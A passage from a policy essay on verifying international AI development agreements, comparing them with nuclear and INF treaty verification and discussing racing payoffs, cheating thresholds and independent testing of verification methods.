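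The comparison also has to include the worst case under an unrestrained race, not just under the agreement. A race might end in disaster because both states release systems they cannot control. If that risk lowers the payoff of a race from 1 to −7, and the payoff of being left behind stays at −17, the acceptable chance of undetected cheating rises from 10 to 50 per cent. Two governments can therefore reach opposite conclusions from identical inspections if one is mainly afraid of being left behind and the other of the disaster a race could cause.

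There is still a good case for demanding more of AI verification than of the INF Treaty. One hidden model could do harm that one hidden missile could not, and nobody can recall its copies. Harack and colleagues therefore make pessimistic assumptions about what cheats can do, in order to find designs that would work even against capable ones. This is a sound way to choose equipment, but it doesn't follow that governments should reject an agreement whenever someone can describe a way around it.

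The nuclear record mostly supports Panda and McKeon's view that politics has obstructed verification more than technology has. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, gives the example of cavity decoupling, in which a state muffles a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method could work, but only with favourable geology and if the state could hide a huge excavation. Opponents of a test ban stressed how well it might work, supporters stressed how difficult it would be, and neither side got its standard of proof from the science.

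Technology is a bigger obstacle for AI than it was for missiles, because satellites cannot show what a chip is calculating and nobody has yet built a complete system that could. Better equipment would remove some of the doubt, but opponents could still use the rest. Daley suggests that independent teams test proposed systems against cheating methods the parties have agreed on beforehand, with open funding and published margins of error. For sensitive tests, a panel that both sides trusted could keep the methods secret and release only the conclusions. The parties would do well to write down first how large a violation they need to detect, how quickly and with what probability. Otherwise either side could wait for the results and then ask for a stricter standard.
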